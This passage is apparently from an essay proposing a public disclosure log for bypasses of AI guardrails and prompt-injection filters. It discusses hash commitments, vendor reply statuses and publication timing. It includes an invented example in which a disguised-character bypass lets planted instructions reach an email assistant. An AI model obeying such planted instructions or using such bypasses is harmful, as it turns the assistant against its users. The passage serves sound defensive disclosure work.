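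Self-published records overrepresent the reports that went badly. Project Zero avoids this by making each entry before anyone knows how the vendor will respond. A log of guardrail bypasses kept the same way could provide a reply rate for each vendor based on all reports, which is currently missing. Finders would have to log every report, including those that turned out to be wrong.

### Proving who was first

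Credit and money can depend on who reported a bypass first. For example, if a second person reports the same flaw within seven days, 0DIN splits the bounty, provided the flaw is of at least medium severity. It times the reports by its own database clock, which finders can't inspect.

A finder can prove that they had a description by a certain date without revealing it. They write the report *m*, choose a long random string *r*, and publish

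c = H(r ‖ m),

where ‖ means joining the two texts and H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, and changing a single letter changes the code completely. Later the finder reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The random string matters for bypasses because their descriptions may be short. Without it, an attacker could guess likely descriptions and check each one against the code.

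Anthropic uses a related method for the software flaws that its Claude models find in open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, its public ledger first shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic sends the report, the ledger adds a status and severity ratings. The project's name and the type of bug appear when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic never removes a hash, so it can't quietly drop findings that turned out badly, and it publicly marks duplicates, withdrawals and corrections.

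The date beside each hash is weaker evidence than the hash itself, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed. To prove a date to a sceptic, a finder needs a copy of the hash held by someone other than Anthropic, such as a public mailing list with its own archive.

The first person to report a bug also isn't necessarily the first to find it. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noticed several entries in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, perhaps because someone else had already found the bug.

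The same article shows how a log exposes the organisation that keeps it to scrutiny. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, identified ten undisclosed findings that had passed Anthropic's own 90-day limit. He also noted that the ledger omitted a flaw Anthropic had publicised. The flaw was listed by November. Anthropic may have been planning to add it anyway, but nobody could have checked without the ledger.

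None of this covers jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and generally not to the reports Anthropic receives. Anthropic has built a detailed public record of how others respond to its reports, but has no equivalent record of its own responses.

### A reply is cheap

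Anthropic's figures also show how far a reply can be from a fix. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them (71%) and patched 629 (12%). In May, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the figures were 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or 6%. (The dashboard calls these flaws "disclosed", which Coopersmith had to explain means reported to maintainers, not made public.)

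Many of these maintainers are swamped and have had little time to patch recently reported problems, so the gap isn't proof of bad faith. But it does show why a log shouldn't count only replies, since a guardrail vendor could get a perfect score by answering every report with a polite template. The log has to record separately whether a person answered, whether the vendor confirmed the bypass, and what it decided to do.

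Customers most need a public log entry when a vendor decides to do nothing about a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative has a useful rule for this case. Its *Disclosure Policy* promises that a flaw the vendor can't or won't fix won't be kept quiet. The programme offers to publish the flaw with workarounds and plans to add a summary of its communication with the vendor.

### How much does an alert give away?

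Project Zero argues that attackers gain nothing from hearing that a complex product contains another flaw, since all complex products do. The same is true of guardrails, so an alert that names only the product is fairly safe. Naming the type of flaw is riskier because it may reveal nearly the whole method of a simple bypass.

Entries that are harmless individually can also give attackers a hint when read together. Project Zero's 2026 table includes 14 reports about Apple's image codecs, the code that reads picture files, all filed on 25 August. Ten were still open in early November. An attacker could reasonably conclude that this code was worth searching for flaws. Five reports in one week about the same small filter would give a similar hint. The log's maintainer could make it weaker by combining the reports into one entry until the vendor has responded.

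### A draft entry

The entry below is for a bypass of Lockkeeper, a hosted prompt injection filter from Weir Software. The bypass, product and company are all invented. The finder reports the bypass on 1 March 2027. Weir confirms it on 10 March and announces on 19 March that it will not fix it.

| Field | Lockkeeper entry | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and finder | 2027-0042, finder anonymous | Within a week of the report |
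| Vendor and product | Weir Software, Lockkeeper | Within a week |
| Report sent | 1 March, to Weir's published security address | Within a week |
| Proof of date | Hash of the full private report | Within a week |
| Next date | 22 March, when the log will record any lack of reply | Within a week |
| Status | Acknowledged, no fix planned (19 March) | Whenever it changes |
| Confirmed by | Weir (10 March) and an independent tester (12 March) | Whenever it changes |
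| Vendor's statement | "This is a known limit of automatic detection. We advise customers to use the strict setting." | As soon as the vendor sends it |
| Harm and severity | Planted instructions can reach an email assistant. Finder's rating: high. Vendor's rating: medium | Once someone other than the finder confirms the bypass, or after 21 days without a reply |
| Advice to customers | Use the strict setting, and require approval before the assistant sends anything | With the harm |
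| Settings and test results | Default setting, 140 of 200 test attacks got through. Strict setting, 30 of 200 | 30 days after customers receive a fix or a warning |
| Family of technique | Disguised characters | 30 days after customers receive a fix or a warning |

The working input never appears. It goes privately to the vendor and the tester.

The status field needs a fixed list of values, or every vendor will describe itself differently:

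- **Sent:** the finder has proof of sending and nothing else.
- **Received:** the vendor's system or staff acknowledged the message without addressing its content.
- **Under review:** a person at the vendor is examining the report.
- **Confirmed, fix planned:** the vendor agrees that the bypass works and intends to act.
- **Fix released:** the entry adds the date of the latest retest and the share of attacks blocked.
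- **Acknowledged, no fix planned:** the vendor agrees that the bypass works and has decided to leave it.
- **Disputed:** the vendor denies that the bypass works or that it matters.
- **No reply:** 21 days have passed without an answer from a person.

"Acknowledged, no fix planned" gives vendors a more honest option than the "Not Affected" beside DeepSeek's name in VU#667211. Anthropic's dashboard has a similar category, "won't fix", for real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to address, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. A guardrail vendor may have an equally good reason, such as that a fix would block too many harmless requests, and the entry should include space for the vendor to explain it.

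The 21 days match the Zero Day Initiative's procedure. The Initiative makes a second attempt after five business days, may turn to an intermediary after five more, and can publish 15 business days after first contact, which is normally three weeks. Whoever keeps a bypass log should make at least one extra attempt before posting "No reply", since the finder may have used the wrong address.

Vendors should have a few days to correct mistakes in an entry before it publicly describes them as silent or unwilling. After that, the log should follow CERT/CC, which copies vendors' statements verbatim into its notes and accepts them even after publication. Weir could add a statement to the Lockkeeper entry a year later, or answer the finder's severity rating with its own, but it couldn't have the entry deleted. If the report turned out to be wrong, the log's keeper would mark it withdrawn and give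 the reason, as Anthropic does.

The last two fields in the table are published last because they would help an attacker most. The test results show which setting is weakest, and the family of technique shows what to try. Weir's customers get their warning on 19 March, so both fields would become public on 18 April. If the technique were dangerous and easy to rebuild, the keeper could withhold its family for longer and still publish the test results, so customers could compare the two settings without learning how the attacks work.
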